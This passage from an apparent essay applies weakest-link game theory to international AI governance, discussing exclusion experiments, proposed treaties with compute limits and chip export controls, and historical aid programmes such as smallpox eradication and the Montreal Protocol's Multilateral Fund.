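Exclusion can work very well in experiments. Arno Riedl, Ingrid Rohde and Martin Strobel let people in groups of 8 and 24 choose whom to play a weakest-link game with. Groups of both sizes reached the highest effort, whereas effort usually collapses in groups of these sizes when people can't choose their partners. People who made high efforts shut out those who did not, and the excluded players learned to raise their effort.

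However, the effect of exclusion depends on the details of the rule. Rachel Croson and colleagues tested a rule that cut the lowest contributor out of the team's earnings. In a weakest-link game, it raised contributions a great deal only when the remaining members received the excluded person's share. Anita Kopányi-Peuker, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof found that teams benefit when members always fear exclusion, which suggests that a trial period for new members is not enough.

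These results are less encouraging for AI than they look. An excluded player can no longer lower the others' minimum, but an AI developer outside a coalition can still cause an accident that harms the coalition's members. Caparrós and Finus raise the same doubt about travel bans in a pandemic, questioning how long countries can keep a disease out in a connected world.

A second kind of experiment is closer to this problem, because players could not avoid one another. In *Institution formation in weakest-link games*, Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025) used the payoffs from the Texas A&M experiments but let people form a team before choosing their efforts. The team formed only if every volunteer then confirmed. Each member proposed an effort, and the whole team automatically made the lowest effort proposed.

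If everybody joins such a team, proposing 7 carries no risk, because nobody can end up making more effort than the rest. Players always started a team and confirmed it about 90% of the time. The group minimum was then typically between 4 and 7, but close to 1 when teams were impossible. Theory predicted that everyone would join and choose 7, so the teams did worse than they could have.

The unanimity rule protects members from one another, but not from a single outsider who chooses 1.

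### Three designs for an AI coalition

The most demanding of the recent proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They start from the view that a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

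The two countries would therefore lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, which could later admit others. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The agreement would limit how much computation developers could use to train a model, measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations:

- Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, used about four times that much.
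- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility.

Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need roughly two to four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After three years of such progress, 16 chips could do what takes 432 with today's methods, so the agreement would also restrict research into better training methods.

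Countries that joined could receive security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If they tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose economic sanctions and then disrupt the work by other means. A coalition needs to make joining attractive and stop outsiders from causing the harm, and the draft tries to do both. Its main weakness is that neither leading country is yet willing to accept it, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

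*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a less drastic treaty, which would require audits of models, security and company management above a certain level of training computation. Development would continue unless an international network of government AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable and paused it.

Countries that doubt the need for a halt might find this easier to join, since they would make the largest sacrifice only if auditors found a serious danger. But the auditors would have to make difficult judgements under pressure. Scholefield and colleagues note that the UK's institute has said its tests cannot certify that a system is safe. A government could dispute any result that threatened its leading company, and a pause would give developers outside the treaty time to catch up.

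Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would ask for much less at first. Andy Burnham set out four principles in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check developers' work; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain wants to agree the compact in 2027, when it chairs the G20 group of large economies.

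Burnham hopes to repeat the success of Gordon Brown, who used the same position to rally countries behind stronger financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, according to a Politico analysis summarised in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both on board. However, Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (2026) reported in September that Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies.

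Burnham's announcement proposed no penalty for countries that stay out. It offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute but did not make this conditional on joining. The compact could still help countries agree on a common standard, which a later agreement could enforce. Britain is putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain may find it harder to persuade others to accept binding rules that it has not yet imposed on itself.

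### Chips as leverage

Advanced chips are the best input for a coalition to control because developers need thousands of them and only a few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Data and research ideas are much easier to copy. Electricity is essential too, but a coalition cannot cut off a country's own power stations.

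A group that represents most of the world economy, such as the G20, can leave out countries that control the supply of chips. Taiwan is not a member, and the Netherlands has no permanent seat of its own, although the European Union does. An AI agreement that relied on chip controls would need Taiwan and the Netherlands to take part, or at least to follow its export rules.

The United States already restricts chip sales to China, but some chips get through. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Lawmakers also worry that Chinese companies obtain chips through intermediaries in Southeast Asia or remotely use chips located in other countries.

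Huang said Nvidia had complied with the controls and had found no proof that Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, had smuggled its chips. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is also investigating and that Congress is considering further controls.

Huang's admission does not show how many chips reach China, and the number of chips that would matter depends on what the coalition is trying to prevent. An H100 running standard 16-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed performs about 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days.

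| Size of training run | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Cost of the chips at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 260 | $8 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,600 | $81 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 26,000 | $810 million |

A few dozen smuggled servers would be enough to break the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, but would make little difference to a contest between the largest developers. Controls that let a few chips through can still preserve a lead, but enforcing a strict ban requires inspectors who can find chips already in the country as well as stop new ones at the border.

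China's own chip production creates a similar difficulty. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's Horinger data centre at 81,000 H100 equivalents, which would be enough for three training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, and Meituan has already trained a model entirely on Chinese chips. A coalition without China could slow Chinese developers by withholding chips, but could not keep them below a limit as low as the draft's.

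Chip controls also give an outsider a reason to join the coalition only if joining would end the controls. A country could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade ban by accepting the treaty's rules. The American controls offer China no such way out, because they do not depend on how carefully Chinese companies develop AI. Tim Scott, the senator who chaired the hearing, said "the key must be thrown away" to the door through which chips might reach China. That would be a reasonable policy for keeping China weak, but it would rule out offering chips in return for restraint.

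The offer will also lose value as Chinese chips improve. If the United States expects to trade chip access for an agreement, it has a reason to do so before China can manage without that access. But China could take the chips and break the agreement later, so the coalition would need to release them gradually or keep them in facilities that inspectors can visit.

### If the outsiders form their own bloc

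Excluding a rival can make it more dangerous. Suppose two groups of developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a combined risk of 19%. One group forms a coalition and halves its own risk to 5%. If the other group does not react, the combined risk falls to 14.5%. But if exclusion convinces the other group to hurry and its risk doubles to 20%, the combined risk rises to 24%. The coalition lowers the combined risk only if the other group's risk stays below about 14.7%.

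Two blocs appear to be forming already. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes rival American and Chinese efforts to shape AI governance. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that China is also courting other countries with open-source AI. If an American-led coalition denies a country access to its best models, that country can therefore turn to Chinese ones, which weakens the threat of exclusion.

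A coalition may also exist mainly to protect its members' lead. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to set AI rules in June 2026. The three companies would benefit if those rules suited the methods they already use. One test of such a coalition is whether it would admit a Chinese developer that met the same safety standards and accepted the same inspections. If not, outsiders cannot improve their position by becoming more careful.

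Scher and colleagues' draft does better on this test because they would give China an equal role from the start and openly accept that the United States would lose its lead. But most other countries would have little say in rules they would be penalized for rejecting. Barrett recalls that when Britain took climate change to the United Nations Security Council, many countries without a seat were angry that such a small group might decide the matter. A two-member council can act quickly, but other countries may see it as the leading powers' attempt to keep AI for themselves.

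Two blocs could still be easier to manage than many independent developers, provided each can control its own members. But if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, both blocs remain tempted to race, and each can put more resources into racing than any of its members could alone.

Chip controls may therefore be most useful against third countries, after the United States and China reach an agreement. Neither could easily force the other to join, but together they could make it very hard for anyone else to build a rival system. Roytburg reports that the two governments held talks on AI in September 2026, even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails.

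## Can stronger players raise the weakest link with help or money?

Stronger players can often pay to raise the weakest link, and may gain from doing so even if they care only about themselves. But help is enough only if the weakest player wants to do more and lacks the means, while an unwilling player needs compensation or pressure. In AI, the donor also has to avoid helping a rival build more dangerous systems.

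### Why a rich player gains by giving

Suppose two countries face the same disease, and the weaker of their control programmes determines how well both are protected. One country has an income of 12 and the other has 3. Each country's payoff is its spending on other things multiplied by the level of protection.

The poor country does best by spending half its income on disease control, which sets the level of protection at 1.5. The rich country matches this and gets a payoff of 15.75. If it spent another 2 on its own programme, protection would stay at 1.5 and its payoff would fall to 12.75. If it gave the 2 to the poor country instead, its payoff would rise to 18.75.

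| Gift | Level of protection | Rich country's payoff | Poor country's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 15.75 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 18.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 18.00 | 9.00 |

*Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) derives the general rule for payoffs of this type. A selfish donor gives until the poor country has a certain share of their combined income, one third in this example, and gives nothing if the poor country already has more than that. Self-interest can therefore narrow only a large gap, so two AI companies of similar size have little reason to give each other money.

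A strong player may also prefer to protect only itself instead of helping a weaker one. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* revisits the standard example of neighbours who build sea walls around an island. If two people split a square island evenly, each has a length of coast equal to two sides of the square to defend. But one of them could build a third length of wall across the middle and be safe whatever the other does. Helping a neighbour is worthwhile only if it costs less than this inner wall. An AI developer can similarly protect its own network from hackers, but it cannot separately protect itself from a rival's system that escapes control and harms everyone.

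### Money or help in kind

In the example above, protection ends up at 2.5 whether the rich country gives 2 in cash or pays for 2 units of disease control directly. If it pays directly, the poor country cuts its own spending on disease control from 1.5 to 0.5, so half of the help in effect goes to other things.

The form of help matters when the income gap is wider. If the incomes are 14 and 1, the best cash gift is 4, which again brings protection to 2.5 and gives the rich country a payoff of 18.75. If the rich country instead spends 3.5 directly on the poor country's programme, the poor country has no spending of its own left to cut. Protection rises to 3.5, and the rich country's payoff rises to 24.5. The poor country would still prefer the cash, because its payoff is 6.25 with cash and 3.5 with direct help.

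The choice between giving money and giving protection directly also depends on each side's production costs. According to Lei and colleagues, Simon Vicary and Todd Sandler showed in 2002 that cash may be better for both countries when they are equally good at producing protection. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology*, add that the case for transfers is stronger when the recipient can produce protection more cheaply than the donor. If the donor can produce it more cheaply, giving the finished product makes more sense. For example, a large AI lab that has already written a set of safety tests can share it with almost no effort, whereas a small lab might need a year to write its own.

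Lei and colleagues tested both kinds of help on 140 students in New Zealand. Each rich player kept the same poor partner for 30 rounds and could make a gift before both chose their contributions. The best shared level was 3. The table shows the averages from round 11 onwards.

| Incomes | Cash only | Help in kind only |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25 and 3.75 | 2.42 | 2.20 |
| 8.25 and 1.75 | 2.46 | 2.77 |

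Cash worked better when incomes were close, mainly because partners wasted less on unmatched contributions. Help in kind worked better when incomes were far apart, partly because poor players who received cash spent too much of it on themselves. The differences were modest, but in the more unequal pairs both kinds of help led to levels far above the 1 that the poor player could sensibly afford alone. When donors could choose, they preferred to give in kind, even in the more equal pairs, where cash worked better.

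By the end, the donors gave close to the ideal amount, but the shared level fell short of 3. Money can make high effort affordable, but each player still has to trust the others to make that effort.

### When each donor waits for another

If only one country is rich, it knows that no other country will pay to strengthen the weakest link, but if several are rich, each may hope that another will pay. Bayer and Urpelainen (2013), in *Funding global public goods*, describe this free riding as the main obstacle to paying for global public goods.

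For example, the three developers from the previous section, A, B and C, value each unit of safety at 2, 6 and 7 respectively. Moving from A's preferred level of 2 to the group's best level of 5 would lower A's payoff by 4.5 and raise B and C's combined payoff by 18, so B and C could easily compensate A.

But if B refuses to pay, C still gains by making a deal with A alone. The best level for A and C together is 4.5, slightly below 5. B then gets 16.875 without paying, compared with 17.5 at level 5, so B will pay at most 0.625 towards a deal among all three. By the same reasoning, C will pay at most 2.5. Together they will pay at most 3.125, which is less than the payment of 4.5 that A needs.

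A deal between A and one donor is still much better than no deal. Caparrós and Finus find that a pair that includes the weakest player can always agree on a payment that leaves both better off. They also find that a deal among all the players is easiest to sustain when one of them values the result far more than the others do. In that case, the whole deal may collapse if anyone leaves, so a player who leaves may lose its benefits. But cooperation tends to bring smaller gains in these cases.

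More donors can make help less likely. Suppose raising the weakest link costs $10 million and is worth $20 million to each donor, so any one of them would pay if it knew nobody else would. If the donors cannot coordinate and all follow the same strategy, each pays with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between paying and not paying. The chance that at least one pays is 75% with two donors, 58% with five and 54% with ten.

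The usual solution is to agree on each donor's share in advance. Kanbur and Sandler propose a common pool for development aid, in which rich countries add to a poor country's general budget instead of choosing their own projects. This reduces duplication, but each donor must still be persuaded to pay in.

### Smallpox and polio

The campaign against smallpox is the clearest case of successful help. When the World Health Organization (WHO) intensified the campaign in 1967, the disease was still endemic in about 31 countries, with an estimated 10 to 15 million cases a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

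According to the WHO's official history, the smallpox eradication campaign cost about $300 million. Foreign donors provided $98 million and the affected countries paid the rest. The United States had been spending about $150 million a year protecting itself from smallpox, so eradication could save it more in one year than all the donors gave during the whole campaign. Much of the help came in kind. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, despite its Cold War rivalry with the United States.

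In *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid*, Jayaraman and Kanbur (1999) explain why donors should treat research and vaccination differently. One country can develop a vaccine for everybody, so the country best at it should do the research and share the result. Vaccination has to happen everywhere, so donors also have to improve the poorest countries' ability to vaccinate.

Polio has been much harder to eradicate. The WHO and its partners began a campaign in 1988 that was meant to finish by 2000. It has cost more than $20 billion and cut cases by over 99%. Caparrós and Finus note that two of the three wild types of the virus are gone. But the remaining type was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025.

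Distrust, rather than lack of money, caused some of the delays. In 2003, leaders in northern Nigeria halted polio vaccination because of rumours that the vaccine caused infertility. The virus spread from Nigeria to about twenty previously polio-free countries. The vaccine was already free, so supplying more would not have helped. Kano, the state that held out longest, resumed vaccination after almost a year. It used vaccine from Indonesia, another country with a large Muslim population, because local leaders trusted that vaccine more.

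### Paying countries to protect the ozone layer

China and India initially stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, partly because replacing the chemicals that damage the ozone layer would cost them money. In 1990 the protocol's members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. Both joined within two years.

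The fund has since provided more than $4 billion. Rich countries' shares follow a formula based on their contributions to the United Nations, which leaves each country less room to wait for the others to pay. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply, and by 2010 they had almost entirely stopped making and using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known of these chemicals. The treaty's trade restrictions also helped, so we can't credit the money alone.

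Monitoring was still necessary despite the money. In 2018 scientists reported, based on air measurements, that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories were apparently still using it to make foam. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities took action.

A scheme under the Kyoto Protocol shows how payments can backfire. Factories could earn carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making a common refrigerant. The credits were worth far more than the cost of destroying the gas, and some factories seem to have produced more of it to earn credits. If AI companies were paid to abandon dangerous projects, some might start such projects to collect the payment.

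### Making reactors and weapons safer

Help with nuclear safety usually worked best when donors could also offer or withhold something else. Before joining the European Union, Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria agreed to close eight old Soviet-designed reactors, and they shut the last one in 2009. The EU promised about €3.8 billion up to 2020 to help with the costs, but the prospect of membership gave them a reason to accept. But in 2016, EU auditors found that dismantling the reactors was behind schedule and that Lithuania still lacked much of the money it needed.

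The United States has paid to secure a former enemy's weapons. In 1991 Congress allowed the government to spend up to $400 million on what became the Nunn–Lugar programme, which helped former Soviet states guard and dismantle nuclear weapons. Over the next two decades the programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads. Russia gained security it could not then afford, and the United States reduced the risk that someone would steal a warhead. Cooperation shrank after 2012, when Russia was richer and no longer wanted to rely on American help.

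Security help can also put both sides' secrets at risk. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons, with equipment such as fences and detectors. But the United States did not share its most advanced weapon locks, and Pakistani officials worried that American devices might contain a hidden off switch.

Aviation regulators combine help with a penalty. In 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico's regulator did not meet international safety standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones, which gave Mexico a reason to comply quickly. American experts then helped Mexico fix the problems, and the restriction ended in 2023.

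### Is an AI developer unable or unwilling?

Help is most useful when an AI developer is the weakest link because it lacks staff, money or knowledge. In *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, Barbieri and Malueg (2019) study a game in which players know only their own costs. They find that reducing even one player's likely costs benefits everyone.

A developer may also understand the risks and have enough money, but decide that safety work is not worth the delay. Free tests would be of little use to it. Security assistance would also be of little use to a company that releases its models openly, because anyone can download them without having to steal them.

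A donor can easily test whether a developer is unwilling by offering help that takes none of its time and reveals none of its secrets. If the developer still refuses, it is probably unwilling, though it might also distrust the donor. Accepting the help is weaker evidence of willingness, because the developer might use it to replace work it would otherwise have paid for, as the poor country did in the earlier example. The donor should therefore check how much total safety work increases, not only whether the developer has used the gift.

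Donors can attach conditions, but they may be reluctant to enforce them. Jayaraman and Kanbur point out that tying aid to a purpose requires penalties for breaking the agreement, and that a donor who cares about the recipient may not want to impose them. *The Hard Challenge of Aid Coordination* (2015) also stresses how hard it is to punish governments that break their promises. In a weakest-link game even a selfish donor has this problem, because cutting off help to a careless developer would make that developer more dangerous to the donor.

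### Which kinds of help could speed up a rival?

Most help with AI safety could also help a developer to build more capable systems, but some kinds carry much less risk than others.

| Kind of help | What it can fix | How it might speed up a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and safety tests | Not knowing what can go wrong | Very little, unless a test explains how to misuse a model |
| Outside evaluators and national institutes | A lack of independent checks | Very little, if evaluators keep developers' secrets |
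| Security assistance | Theft of a dangerous model | Indirectly, by protecting the rival's secrets too |
| Methods for making models follow instructions | Unreliable behaviour | Considerably, because reliable models are more useful |
| Unrestricted money or chips | A general lack of resources | The most, because the developer can spend them on capability |

Tests and incident reports are the easiest to share. But Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in how a tester words a question can strongly affect a model's score, so two developers could use the same questions and still get results that aren't comparable. Donors would need to share the full procedure and train people to use it. National institutes could do some of this work. By early 2025, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had set up AI safety institutes or similar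 bodies, but many other countries had nobody to check a developer's claims.

General security advice, such as how to limit employees' access, reveals little about the donor's own systems. Sending engineers into a rival's data centre would be much harder to agree on, for the same reasons that limited American help to Pakistan.

Methods for controlling AI are a more difficult case, because a developer that has delayed a model for being unreliable may release it sooner after receiving such a method. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began partly as safety research but also helped turn language models into popular products.

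Suppose a risky project has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a shared method halves that to 5%. If the developer then runs two such projects instead of one, the total risk is 9.75%, which removes nearly all the benefit. With three projects it is 14.3%, which is worse than before. A developer that was already going as fast as it could would have less room to speed up. Sharing a method is therefore safest when something other than danger was limiting the developer, provided the developer will use the method.

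### Who should receive a subsidy?

Governments could pay developers for safety work that benefits other people. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to competing businesses. The supplier may spend too little on safety because its fees do not reflect the full benefit to its customers. A legal minimum increases safety, but a strict one reduces profits and could drive the supplier out of the market. A subsidy could avoid that problem. But the analysis covers everyday harms such as bad advice, not catastrophes.

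Paying the least careful developer, as the logic of the weakest link suggests, may be the wrong approach in a race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors that divide their spending between safety and performance. In this model, a subsidy often does more for safety if it goes to the more productive developer. Subsidising a developer that is much more concerned about safety than its rivals usually helps too, but subsidising one that is only slightly more concerned often makes things worse. Governments would find it hard to tell these two cases apart.

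Jensen and colleagues also found that, among equal competitors, a higher price for computing power improves safety only if extra spending increases performance faster than it increases safety. Otherwise the higher price can reduce safety, because developers need computing power for safety work too. A discount on computing power that developers can use only for testing would be less risky than a general discount, though they could still spend the savings on performance.

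A subsidy for the weakest developer makes most sense when that developer could cause a disaster without winning the race. The subsidy should then pay for specific work that an outsider can check, such as securing a model or fixing a known fault.

### Sharing the benefits in return for restraint

An unwilling developer may accept limits if its rivals compensate it. The payments could be small compared with what the leaders earn. Z.ai, for example, has only about a hundredth of Anthropic's revenue, so paying it to delay an open release for six months might cost little. But the company and the Chinese government may also value the prestige and influence that open models bring, so the compensation might have to exceed Z.ai's lost revenue. Other developers could also demand payment, and new ones might start up to receive it.

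Sharing the prize would avoid the need to pay each new developer separately. In Abraham and colleagues' example of a prisoner's dilemma, the winner gets 100 and the loser 20, and the expected gain from accelerating alone is 16, more than the loss of 10 from added risk. If the winner had to give 20 to the loser, the payoffs would be 80 and 40, and the gain from accelerating alone would fall to 8. The race would then be a stag hunt, and holding back would be worthwhile for a country at least 80% confident that the other would too.

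This works only if the loser believes the winner will pay. A country with a decisive lead in AI might be strong enough to break its promise. Rivals could reduce this risk by sharing benefits throughout the race, for example by giving each other access to medical advances made with AI, or by owning part of each other's leading companies. Each instalment should be large enough to make restraint worthwhile until the next one, so that neither side has to rely on a single payment after the race.
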